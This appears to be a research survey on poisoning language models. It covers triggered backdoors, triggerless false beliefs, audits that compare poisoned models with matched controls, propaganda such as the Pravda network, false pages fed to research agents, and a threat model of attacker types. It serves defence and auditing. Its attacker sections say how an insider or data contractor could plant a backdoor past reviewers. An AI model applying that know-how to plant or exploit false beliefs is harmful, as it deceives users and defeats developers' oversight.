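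The researchers tested the method on five sets of false claims in each of four models. In 16 of the 20 cases, text generated without any hint about the subject revealed at least two specific details of the claims, such as names or numbers. An auditor would still have to check which details were false. The text also repeatedly mentioned Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an expert invented by the model that wrote the training documents. The method was designed for narrow fine-tuning, and a claim spread among billions of pretraining documents would be much harder to isolate.

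*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) measured what happens when the auditor's list of subjects is incomplete. The poisoned models added planted content to one kind of task, for example by mentioning Guatemala in short verses. The method compares a fine-tuned model with its base model on 141 tasks and keeps the three where the two models' next-token probabilities differ most. It then looks for wording that appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's replies but in none of the base model's.

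Among 108 poisoned Llama models, the method identified the poisoned task in 56, including 45 of the 53 that produced the planted content at least 60% of the time. When the researchers removed the poisoned task from the list, 100 of the 108 models passed as clean.

### Telling poison from ordinary error

A false answer doesn't prove that someone planted it, because models also repeat common misconceptions. Comparing the model with a matched control narrows the search, because the control makes many of the same mistakes. Suppose a clean model would get 500 of an auditor's 10,000 questions wrong, and poisoning adds one more false answer. If the control gives the same wrong answer to 450 of those 501 questions, the auditor has 51 left to examine.

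Some of those 51 differences will be due to chance, since two clean models trained with different random seeds also disagree. For some comparisons, Tian and Rizoiu therefore trained two truthful models, A and B, for each poisoned model P, and calculated

excess = T(A, P) − ½[T(A, B) + T(B, A)].

Here T(X, Y) is the share of cases in which model X chooses correctly and model Y chooses the planted answer.

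A control can also show that further training, rather than the false text, caused the damage, as with the MMLU scores in the first section. After training on false capitals, Llama 3.1 8B gave an invalid reply to 648 of 768 questions that asked it to choose between A and B. The control trained on true capitals gave an invalid reply to all 768.

A base model is still a useful comparison when no matched control exists. Sun and colleagues' detector checks whether suspicious wording also appears in the base model's replies. The full method flagged one of 30 clean models, and removing this check raised the number to 28.

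A defender may have no clean model, as in the tests by Hughes and colleagues. To train a matched control, a developer must first decide which text to leave out, which is easier if they already suspect a particular website or contractor. An outside auditor could compare the model with a rival company's, but both models may have learned from the same false pages.

### When a model knows the wrong answer but seldom uses it

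Tian and Rizoiu used a guessing game to test whether direct answers predict decisions. They trained eight models on false statements such as "The capital of France is Berlin", with 1,000 statements for each targeted country. The matched controls received true statements in the same places.

The game uses eight cards with city names, including the true capital and the planted one. The model can't see the full set, and it answers seven yes-or-no questions, each asking whether a country's capital is one of four named cities. A fixed rule then picks the card that best fits the answers. The questions overlap enough for the rule to correct any single wrong answer. Because the rule never changes, any difference between two models' picks must come from their answers.

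| Model | False capital preferred when asked directly | False card picked, control → poisoned | Correct card picked, control → poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 100.0% | 6.9% → 21.3% | 56.5% → 34.4% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 100.0% | 1.6% → 5.6% | 88.7% → 85.1% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 97.2% | 1.8% → 4.9% | 91.4% → 87.6% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 96.4% | 2.4% → 6.8% | 84.7% → 79.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 99.4% | 1.1% → 2.8% | 95.8% → 88.4% |
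| Gemma 2 9B | 98.6% | 3.1% → 13.4% | 88.1% → 61.7% |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 99.6% | 0.3% → 2.7% | 99.4% → 96.1% |
| Kimi Linear 48B | 95.8% | 2.6% → 6.4% | 84.2% → 78.9% |

When asked directly, the poisoned models preferred the false capital in 95.8 to 100% of cases. In the game, they picked the false card only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than their controls. The researchers call this mismatch between direct answers and decisions an audit gap.

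The gap probably comes from the form of the questions. The direct questions were sentences to complete, much like the training statements, while the game asked about membership of a group. The rule's tolerance for errors doesn't explain the gap. In the smallest model, a single yes-or-no question that separated the two capitals led to the false side 42.4% of the time, compared with 27 to 29% in clean models, and the full game showed about the same increase.

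A wrong answer that looks unrelated to the poison can still come from it, because a model that mixes answers based on the true and false capitals can end up choosing a third city. This may explain some of the other wrong picks noted earlier for Gemma 2 9B. In the smallest model, accuracy fell from 68.7% to 54.7% on questions where the two capitals lead to different answers, but rose from 73.1% to 76.2% on the others.

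A direct audit can also miss poisoning that changes a model's behavior. When trained on 500 false statements per country alongside 465 true ones, the smallest model still preferred the true capital in 15 of 33 cases. Those facts would pass a direct audit, but they accounted for 26 of the 63 games in which the control model picked correctly and the poisoned model picked the false answer. After adjusting for disagreement between clean models, false picks rose by 6.1 percentage points for facts that passed the direct question and 6.6 points for those that failed it.

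The facts that passed did so only narrowly. Before poisoning, the model typically rated their true capitals about 100 million times as probable as the false ones, measured per token. After poisoning, it rated them about 1.2 times as probable. An auditor who recorded only which answer the model preferred would miss almost all of this change.

The doses were heavy, with documents containing false statements making up about 21% of the two smallest models' training tokens at 500 statements per country and 35% at 1,000. The main comparison is fairly solid, with five training runs for each of eight models, but the result for facts that passed comes from only three runs of a very small model. A similar test at 1.5 billion parameters also found false picks among facts that passed, though fewer.

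### When the story outlasts the number

Tian and Rizoiu also studied a false claim that had circulated in the real world. During Australia's 2019–20 bushfires, Facebook posts said that police in New South Wales had arrested more than 180 arsonists. AAP FactCheck's *Are arson figures on social media a bushfire beat-up?* (2021) rated a similar claim false. Police had taken legal action against 183 people for fire-related offences, but had charged only 24 over deliberately lit bushfires. CNN (2020) reported that another 53 faced action for ignoring a total fire ban and 47 for allegedly dropping a lit cigarette or match.

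The researchers trained three copies of a Qwen model on the false posts, three on corrected versions and three on neutral text. The false passages made up 1.76% of the training tokens. The researchers then gave each copy 12 prompts that asked for summaries, opinions and public briefings about the fires without stating the claim. This gave 36 answers for each kind of text.

Models trained on the false posts reported arson arrests in 15 of the 36 answers, compared with 1 after neutral text and 3 after corrected text. The number ranged from 2 to 8 of 12 answers across the three copies.

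Only seven of the 15 false answers gave the number 183, while others gave 13, 18 or 133. An audit that searched for 183 would miss eight of the false answers and could also flag a correct statement about the 183 people who faced legal action.

To test the number and the story separately, the researchers trained models on passages rewritten to change only one of them. Each row below covers 12 answers.

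| Number in the training text | Legal wording in the training text | Answers reporting arson arrests | Answers giving exactly 183 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 0 |
| 24 | Arrests for arson | 7 | 0 |
| 183 | Charges over alleged deliberately lit fires | 0 | 5 |
| 183 | Arrests for arson | 8 | 5 |

The models learned the false story from the wording of the training text, whether or not the number in it was right. After training on text that described arson arrests but gave the correct number, one model wrote that "24 people" had been "arrested for arson". Checking only the number would not catch the error in that sentence.

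A false number can also keep affecting a model's decisions after the model mostly stops repeating it. The researchers asked models how many people were charged over deliberately lit fires, then tested whether the answer exceeded 50 or 100. The true figure is 24, so it exceeds neither. As training continued, replies giving the false number, 183, fell from 22 to 3 of 48, mostly because the models gave 133 instead, but wrong decisions rose from 78 to 86 of 96. The false posts explain only some of these wrong decisions, since models trained on neutral text were also wrong in 68 of 96, and those trained on corrected text in 48.

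### Does training on the truth repair the model?

Removing the falsehood from later training data may not help. Tian and Rizoiu trained poisoned Qwen2.5 1.5B models further on geography statements that left out the targeted countries. After 2,048 updates, the models began their answers with the false city on 146 of 165 prompts, up from 121.

Training on the true capitals restored the direct answers. In one experiment, the poison had replaced every true statement about the targeted capitals. After correction, the models preferred the true capital in 96.4 to 100% of comparisons, so they would pass a direct audit. But they picked the correct card in only 10.8% of games, slightly below the 12.5% expected from guessing. Clean models given the same retraining picked it in 88.4%.

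After correction, the poisoned models seem to have lost the ability to answer this kind of question, so their low score doesn't mean that the false belief survived. They scored between 81 and 94% before correction, and afterwards they picked the false card in only 25 of 825 games. They answered "true" about half the time, whether the correct answer was true or false. Even when the true and false capitals were in the same group, they were right only 39.1% of the time, compared with 86.1% for the corrected clean models. The experiment doesn't identify the cause of this loss.

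In the corrected models, the false capitals themselves had little remaining influence on the choices. This differs from the continued influence effect in people, in which false claims continue to shape reasoning after a retraction (*Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, 2025).

Correction did much less damage when the poison had added false statements beside the true ones. The models preferred the true capital in 98.8% of comparisons, and their game accuracy fell from 88.8% to 82.7%. This case is probably closer to an attack on web data, where true pages usually remain in the corpus. Some trace of the poison remained after correction, since the poisoned models used the false capital in 125 of 165 games when the researchers told them to, compared with 72 for corrected clean models.

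The large loss after correction was measured in one model over three training runs. The researchers screened nine combinations of model and subject, but six failed the entry test before any poisoning. In two of the remaining three, some clean control models also fell below the required score after further training, so the loss can be linked to earlier poisoning only in the Qwen models trained on capitals.

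A developer could instead supply the correct fact when the model answers. In a small test on one corrected model, adding the true capital to the prompt raised correct picks from 43 of 55 to all 55, while adding an irrelevant fact raised them only to 44. In the bushfire study, when prompts correctly explained the legal categories, models trained on the false posts made no claims of arson arrests in 12 answers. Supplying facts this way leaves the weights unchanged, and the developer has to know which fact to supply. The knowledge-graph check by Alber and colleagues also works on replies without repairing the model.

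### What an audit should include

An audit should ask for the same fact in several ways, because no single wording reliably reveals the most false answers. Tian and Rizoiu asked a poisoned Llama model for 12 capitals. They found one false answer when they counted only replies that consisted of a city name, and six in the same set of replies when they also counted full sentences. When they asked for one-sentence descriptions instead, 11 of 12 were false. A poisoned Qwen model gave the false capital in 11 of 12 short answers but the correct one in all 12 descriptions.

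The audit also needs tasks that use the fact without asking for it. Asking for intermediate steps in these tasks can expose a falsehood that a correct final answer hides. One poisoned model correctly gave the Chilean peso when asked for the currency of Chile's capital, but answered Berlin and the euro when told to name the capital first. Across 231 such questions to three poisoned models, the models gave the false city's currency or continent 63 times when they named the capital first and once when they gave only the answer.

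An audit also needs to run the same tasks on clean models, because they too can pass over errors during routine work. Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing but Not Correcting*, gave eight unpoisoned models 300 false claims, on their own and inside ordinary work requests. The models corrected 80 to 99% of the claims presented alone, but went along with 19 to 90% of those same claims when they appeared in a task. The falsehoods were in the prompts, so the results don't measure implanted beliefs, but they show how an auditor who doesn't test a clean model for comparison could mistake ordinary compliance for poisoning.

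For longer replies, the auditor should mark each part of a claim separately: who was involved, what happened, how many and why. One reply per prompt may also be too few. The bushfire copy that repeated the false story least did so in 2 of 12 answers. At that rate, an auditor would need about 17 independent replies for a 95% chance of seeing the story at least once, and more to show that it appeared more often than in a control.

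After any correction, the auditor should repeat the whole set of tests on both the repaired model and a clean model given the same retraining. Otherwise, the developer could see that the model now answers the direct question correctly and miss that it has lost an ability, or could blame the original poison for damage caused by the repair.

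## Which attackers would each form serve?

A secret trigger is useless to an attacker until it reaches a prompt, whereas triggerless poisoning may change the answer for anyone who asks about the subject. The choice between the two therefore depends heavily on how an attacker could get a trigger into a prompt.

### Getting the trigger into a prompt

A triggered backdoor can serve an attacker who writes part of the model's input, but only if someone else relies on the reply. Suppose a recruiter has an assistant summarise job applications, and one applicant's letter contains the trigger for a false claim that a certain college is accredited. The recruiter reads the false claim in the summary, while people who ask about the college without the trigger still get the truth.

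The attacker can also put the trigger on a web page that the model reads while answering. But anyone who controls such a page could write the falsehood on it directly, so the trigger helps only if the page has to look harmless to other readers or if the model would doubt the claim when stated openly.

Otherwise, the attacker has to choose words that the victims will type themselves. With the invented probabilities from the first section (0.91 with the trigger, 0.04 without it and 0.78 for triggerless poisoning), a backdoor misleads as many ordinary users as triggerless poisoning only if the share s of questions containing the trigger satisfies

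0.91s + 0.04(1 − s) = 0.78,

which gives s ≈ 0.85. Hardly any word appears in 85% of the questions on a subject except the name of the subject. An attacker who wants to persuade the public therefore needs a default belief or a topic trigger. A rare string suits someone who wants to deceive a chosen victim while everyone else, including the people who evaluate the model, gets the truth.

### The state propagandist

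A government that wants to change what foreigners believe about a war can publish as much text as it likes, but it usually can't tamper with a developer's private data or get millions of people to type a trigger. Triggerless poisoning suits it well because the false belief appears by default. The government can also edit other people's pages. Zhang and colleagues cite a conservative estimate that well-timed edits could get into the saved copies of 6.5% of English Wikipedia, which developers often weight more heavily than other text.

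The best-known suspected attempt is the Pravda network, a group of websites that republish pro-Russian material in many languages. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), a paper on training a multilingual model, the French agency VIGINUM exposed more than 190 of these sites in February 2024. The sites published over 3.6 million articles that year, apparently more to fill training data than to attract human readers. The American Sunlight Project, which studies disinformation, named the tactic "LLM grooming". ISD's *Link by link* (2025) put the total at more than 6 million articles by November 2025.

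These totals are a poor guide to the dose a model would receive. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) reports that the network only copies material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. Developers usually remove duplicates from training data, and Slocum and colleagues found that repeating documents implanted an implausible claim less well than adding new ones. Translation may get some copies past this filtering, since software that looks for matching text won't recognise the same article in another language.

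Some of the material reaches the places where developers collect text. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) found it in Common Crawl, and DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) had found Wikipedia articles citing the network as a source. Its presence in Common Crawl doesn't mean that it got through a developer's filters or changed a model. The developers of TildeOpen excluded the network's domains, along with others under EU sanctions, and filtered Russian-language text by topic. They knew of no earlier model whose developers had filtered for state propaganda in this way.

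### Do chatbots repeat the network's claims?

In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* criticises NewsGuard for withholding its full list of prompts, using obscure questions designed to get past safeguards, and counting answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that endorsed it.

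Later audits produced very different rates, partly because they asked different questions. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* used 13 prompts based on false claims, some widely debunked and others too obscure to have been debunked. *Talking points* (Maristany de las Casas, 2025) varied how strongly a question pushed the chatbot towards a pro-Russian answer. A study by the think tank Demos, summarised in InternetUA's *Дослідження* (2026), concentrated on claims from one sanctioned Russian organisation. GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) chose subjects with little or no mainstream coverage. *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026) asked about Latvia's parliamentary election in three languages. *Are Chatbots Spreading Propaganda?* (Greene and Shapiro, 2026) used 6,000 questions generated from both Kremlin propaganda and ordinary news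 about Ukraine.

| Audit | Answers | Result |
|---|---|---|
| *LLMs grooming or data voids?* | 416 | 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited the Pravda network |
| Maristany de las Casas | 300 | 18% cited Russian state-attributed sources, with only two links to the Pravda network |
| Demos | 3,000 | About one in six supported or strengthened the organisation's claims |
| GDI | 256 | About 70% repeated a contested or false claim |
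| Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues | 18,263 | Hostile-state sources appeared in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones |
| Greene and Shapiro | Nearly 90,000 | Fewer than 10% agreed with Kremlin narratives |

The 70% and 10% figures can both be right. GDI looked for the weakest spots, while Greene and Shapiro included the kind of question that ordinary users ask, on which the rate was even lower. "Repeated" also covers answers that attributed the claim to Russia or cast doubt on it. Of the answers that repeated a claim, Mistral Large presented it as true in 48% and Claude Sonnet 5 in 28%. These are still high rates, equal to about 34% and 20% of all their answers.

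None of these rates isolates the effect of poisoned training. A chatbot with web search may repeat a claim because it learned the claim in training or because it has just found it on a web page. In one test, GDI asked whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, which it had not. Russian state media had made the claim in July 2026, and by August Mistral was giving it as fact, so the answer almost certainly came from search. Mistral's eight replies also varied, from a flat yes to a statement that no evidence existed.

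*LLMs grooming or data voids?* attributes most of the problem to data voids, subjects on which a search finds few reliable pages. Nearly all of the 34 answers that cited the network came in response to narrow questions about details the mainstream press had not covered. The paper argues that successful grooming would have produced such citations for all kinds of questions.

That inference is weaker than it looks, because poisoned training text would also work best on obscure subjects, where few true statements compete with it. Either explanation would therefore lead us to expect trouble with narrow questions. The two could also both be true, since a propagandist can look for a void and fill it. The links are better evidence for search, because a model answering only from its weights has no retrieved page to cite, and the audit found no invented addresses.

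Data voids explain the Latvian audit's results less well. Hostile-state sources appeared most often on well-documented topics, and only 1% of those citations were to the Pravda network, while most were to openly Russian state media and institutions. Bergmanis-Korāts and colleagues mainly blame the way assistants choose sources in Russian, partly because the rate did not rise before the election. A campaign that had run steadily for years would not produce a rise either, but the breakdown of citations does suggest that the covert network matters much less than ordinary state media.

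GDI also tried blocking 191 sites from Claude's searches. Those sites appeared in the search results for 30 of 34 answers without the block and for only one with it. Yet the number of answers that agreed with the false claim barely differed, at 10 of 34 in one condition and 13 in the other. The sample is too small to settle anything, but one possible reason is that the claims had spread to other sites. Asking about older claims with search switched off would show how much of the agreement comes from the model's weights.

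### State media in training data

There is better evidence that ordinary state media have affected models through training. In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched the Chinese part of CulturaX, an open training dataset, for text that overlapped heavily with two collections of news. One contained newspaper articles printed from government scripts, and the other came from an app that teaches Xi Jinping's ideas. About 3.1 million documents matched, or 1.64% of the total. That is 41 times the number from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions, the share that matched ranged from about 3% to 24%.

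Only 12% of the matching documents came from a known government or news domain. The rest had spread to other parts of the web, so a blocklist of those domains would miss most of this text.

To test whether such text changes a model, the researchers continued pretraining copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen little Chinese, each on one of three sets of documents. The sets were scripted news, unscripted articles from state-controlled media on the same subjects and dates, and a random sample of other Chinese web text. They then gave each model ordinary post-training in English. Almost 80% of the time, the model trained on 6,400 scripted articles answered a Chinese question about China's politics more favourably to the government than the original model did.

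The other two sets also made the answers more favourable, but by less, so the comparison separates the effect of the scripts from the effect of training on more Chinese text. When asked whether China is an autocracy, the original model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered that China is a democracy. This differs from triggerless poisoning only in intent, although the researchers measured favourability and did not test a specific false fact.

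Commercial models show signs of the same influence. When given the first half of 20-word phrases typical of Chinese state media, they correctly completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases, which suggests that the phrases were in their training data. When GPT-3.5 answered the same questions about China in Chinese and in English, human judges found the Chinese-language answer more favourable to the government 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects, the judges split about evenly.

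The researchers then compared 37 countries that are home to at least 70% of the speakers of their main language. The less free a country's press, the more answers in its own language tended to favour its government. Good Authority's *State media control impacts the output of US-based LLMs* describes the same pattern in GPT-5.5, a more recent model.

A correlation between countries can have other causes. For example, people who write in a country's language may like its government more than foreigners do. Waight and colleagues say that none of their studies is decisive on its own. Language doesn't always have the expected effect either. *Friend or Foe?* (Kamińska and Klynina, 2026) compared models adapted for Ukrainian and for Russian users. In Russian, the Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and the Russian-oriented one rejected it most strongly.

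If the effect is real, the language of the question behaves like a very broad trigger. A state could influence people who use its language while English-speaking testers see little change. Graf and colleagues add that an attacker could more easily saturate the available text in a language that is rare on the web. Waight and colleagues believe the influence so far has been unintentional, but their results give governments a reason to try it deliberately.

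### The cheaper alternative: a false page at answer time

A propagandist can leave a model's training alone and hope that an assistant finds a false page while answering a question. In *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (July 2026), Zhu, Li and colleagues tested this on research agents, which run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had a language model write documents supporting it. They tested two open-source agents, each with three models.

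On average, 54.7% of reports adopted the false conclusion when one false document was among the sources, compared with none when there were no false documents. More false documents raised the rate only slightly, to a peak of 61.0% at three. Google's Gemini Deep Research, tested with its normal web search also running, adopted the conclusion in 27% of reports with one false document and 54% with three.

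How the documents were presented mattered more than where they ranked in the search results. With three documents, the open-source agents adopted the conclusion in 61.0% of reports when the documents looked like academic papers and 37.5% when they looked like social media posts. Timing mattered even more. A false document that arrived just before the agent wrote its report succeeded 85.5% of the time, compared with 40.5% for one present from the start, probably because the agent had no chance to find contrary evidence.

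The agents failed even though the falsehoods were detectable. When asked to check the documents, five models with web search had each classified every one as misleading. Telling one of the agents to verify its evidence, and then having a second agent check the report, lowered the failure rate from 60–76% to 15–62%, depending on the model.

However, the researchers put the documents directly into the pool that the agents searched. On the open web, a page has to be found first:

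P(false answer) = P(model searches) × P(it finds the page) × P(it adopts the claim).

Suppose an assistant runs a search for half of the questions it gets on a subject, and one search in ten finds the attacker's page. If it then gives the false answer 54.7% of the time, as in the experiment, the false answer would appear in about 2.7% of all responses on that subject. The chance of finding the attacker's page could be far higher on a subject with few other pages, which makes these "data voids" valuable to an attacker.

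An attacker can also shift a model's views with true statements, which a fact-checker would not flag. In *Factual Yet One-Sided*, Yang, Dong and colleagues (2026) added true but one-sided documents to a collection covering 210 controversial questions. When these made up about 19% of the documents on each topic, all four models they tested shifted towards the favoured side.

A false web page would serve many attackers better than poisoned training text. The page can work as soon as a search engine lists it, and the attacker can check the result the same day. Poisoned text has to get into a training corpus and past the filters, and its effect has to survive post-training. The attacker may also have to wait months for a new model before finding out whether it worked.

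### What poisoned training still offers

A false web page affects an answer only if the model searches and finds the page, whereas a false belief in the weights affects every product built on the model, including those without web access. The belief can also influence tasks in which nobody thinks to look the fact up. For example, a programmer who gets code for controlling an oven with a false baking temperature in it has no citation to check.

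The belief also lasts after the page is gone. A search company can remove a false page for everyone within hours, but a developer has to retrain the model or add a correction, and people who have downloaded the weights may keep using the old version. Slocum and colleagues also found that trained beliefs are harder to dislodge than claims in a prompt.

The two methods could reinforce each other. A model that already leans towards a claim may be quicker to accept a page that supports it, and would be worse at judging whether that page is reliable. Zhu and colleagues' second defence, for example, used the model that had written the report to check it. Nobody seems to have tested this combination with a poisoned model.

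Search can also work against poisoned training, because a model that looks up a well-documented fact will mostly find pages that contradict the false belief in its weights. Poisoned training therefore has the clearest advantage when the model answers from memory, or when the subject is so obscure that a search would find little to correct the belief.

### The seller

A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its printers has much the same problem as the propagandist, but less money. Its customers will ask which printer is best without typing a secret string, so the company needs either a changed default preference or a trigger as broad as the word "printer".

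The brand experiments are not very encouraging for such a seller, because fine-tuning removed most of the preference in the larger models that Graf and colleagues tested. A shopping assistant is also likely to look up current prices and reviews, which change faster than training data. The seller can influence what it finds through ordinary marketing, and the results of Yang and colleagues suggest that true but selective claims may be enough. Poisoning would make more sense for a claim that stays relevant for years, such as a supposed safety problem with a rival's product, but the rival has a strong reason to notice and complain.

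### The contributor of fine-tuning data

A contractor who writes example conversations supplies far less text than a web publisher, but each example has more effect on the model. The attack comes late in training, so little training remains to weaken it. Backdoors that change a model's language have needed fewer than 100 poisoned examples at this stage.

This contributor could use either form. Someone who wants to deceive one customer of the finished model would choose a trigger, if they could later get it into that customer's prompts. Someone with a political cause would do better with a topic trigger, like the one that made Alpaca describe Joe Biden negatively.

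Reviewers are the main obstacle. Zhang and colleagues point out that developers often check this data by hand and select it carefully. A reviewer may notice a meaningless string or a false statement on a familiar subject, so an attacker would be less likely to be caught using a date or a writing style as the trigger and making the false claim about something obscure.

### The insider

An employee with access to training has the most control. The insider can choose the poisoned and clean examples, place them late in training and set the learning rate, which in Sutradhar and Roger's experiment affected whether a belief tied to a cue also appeared without it. The insider may also know which tests the model must pass. This control and knowledge favour a backdoor with a rare trigger, since colleagues will examine the model's ordinary answers closely before release.

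Insiders can also more easily change the instructions or software around the model. Waight and colleagues mention that xAI acknowledged such a change had steered its chatbot, Grok, towards a particular political topic. This kind of change works at once and needs no poisoned data, but other staff can find it in the software's records and reverse it. A backdoor in the weights is harder to trace to a person. The main obstacle to planting one is the developer's own security, such as logs of who changed the data and a requirement that a second person approve each change.

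### The distributor of altered weights

Anyone can download an open model, alter it and offer the result to others. In July 2023 the company Mithril Security demonstrated this with PoisonGPT. It used a method called ROME to edit one association directly in the weights of GPT-J, an open model with six billion parameters. The edited model named Yuri Gagarin as the first man on the Moon. The company then uploaded the model to the model-sharing site Hugging Face under a name one letter away from that of GPT-J's developer, EleutherAI. On a benchmark about toxic language, the edited model's accuracy differed from the original's by only 0.1%.

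PoisonGPT used no poisoned training data and no trigger. It produced a false default belief, which anyone could expose by asking about the Moon landing but a general benchmark was unlikely to reveal. The demonstration is also dated. The model was small even then, and a newer editing method that Slocum and colleagues tried often implanted only a fragment of a false claim. A distributor who fine-tunes a model instead of editing it can do more, because nobody else filters the data or trains the model afterwards.

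The better form for a distributor depends on the victims. A default belief would reach everyone who uses the model, while a trigger would help the model pass testing by a company that evaluates models before adopting them. Either way, people first have to choose the distributor's copy over the original. Users can download the model from its developer and check that the files match, but this doesn't help with a version openly offered as an improvement, because its weights are supposed to be different.

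| Attacker | Access | Need | Likely form | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State propagandist | Web pages and state media | To persuade many people | Default belief, perhaps strongest in one language | True text on the same subject |
| Seller | Web pages and reviews | To appear in ordinary recommendations | Default preference or topic trigger | Weak survival through post-training |
| Contributor of fine-tuning data | A few hundred examples late in training | To deceive one customer or slant one subject | Backdoor or topic trigger | Human review |
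| Insider | Data, training settings and tests | To pass evaluation and avoid being traced | Backdoor with a rare trigger | Internal logs and approvals |
| Distributor of altered weights | The whole model | To get people to adopt the copy | Default belief for reach, backdoor to pass tests | Users who get the original from its developer |
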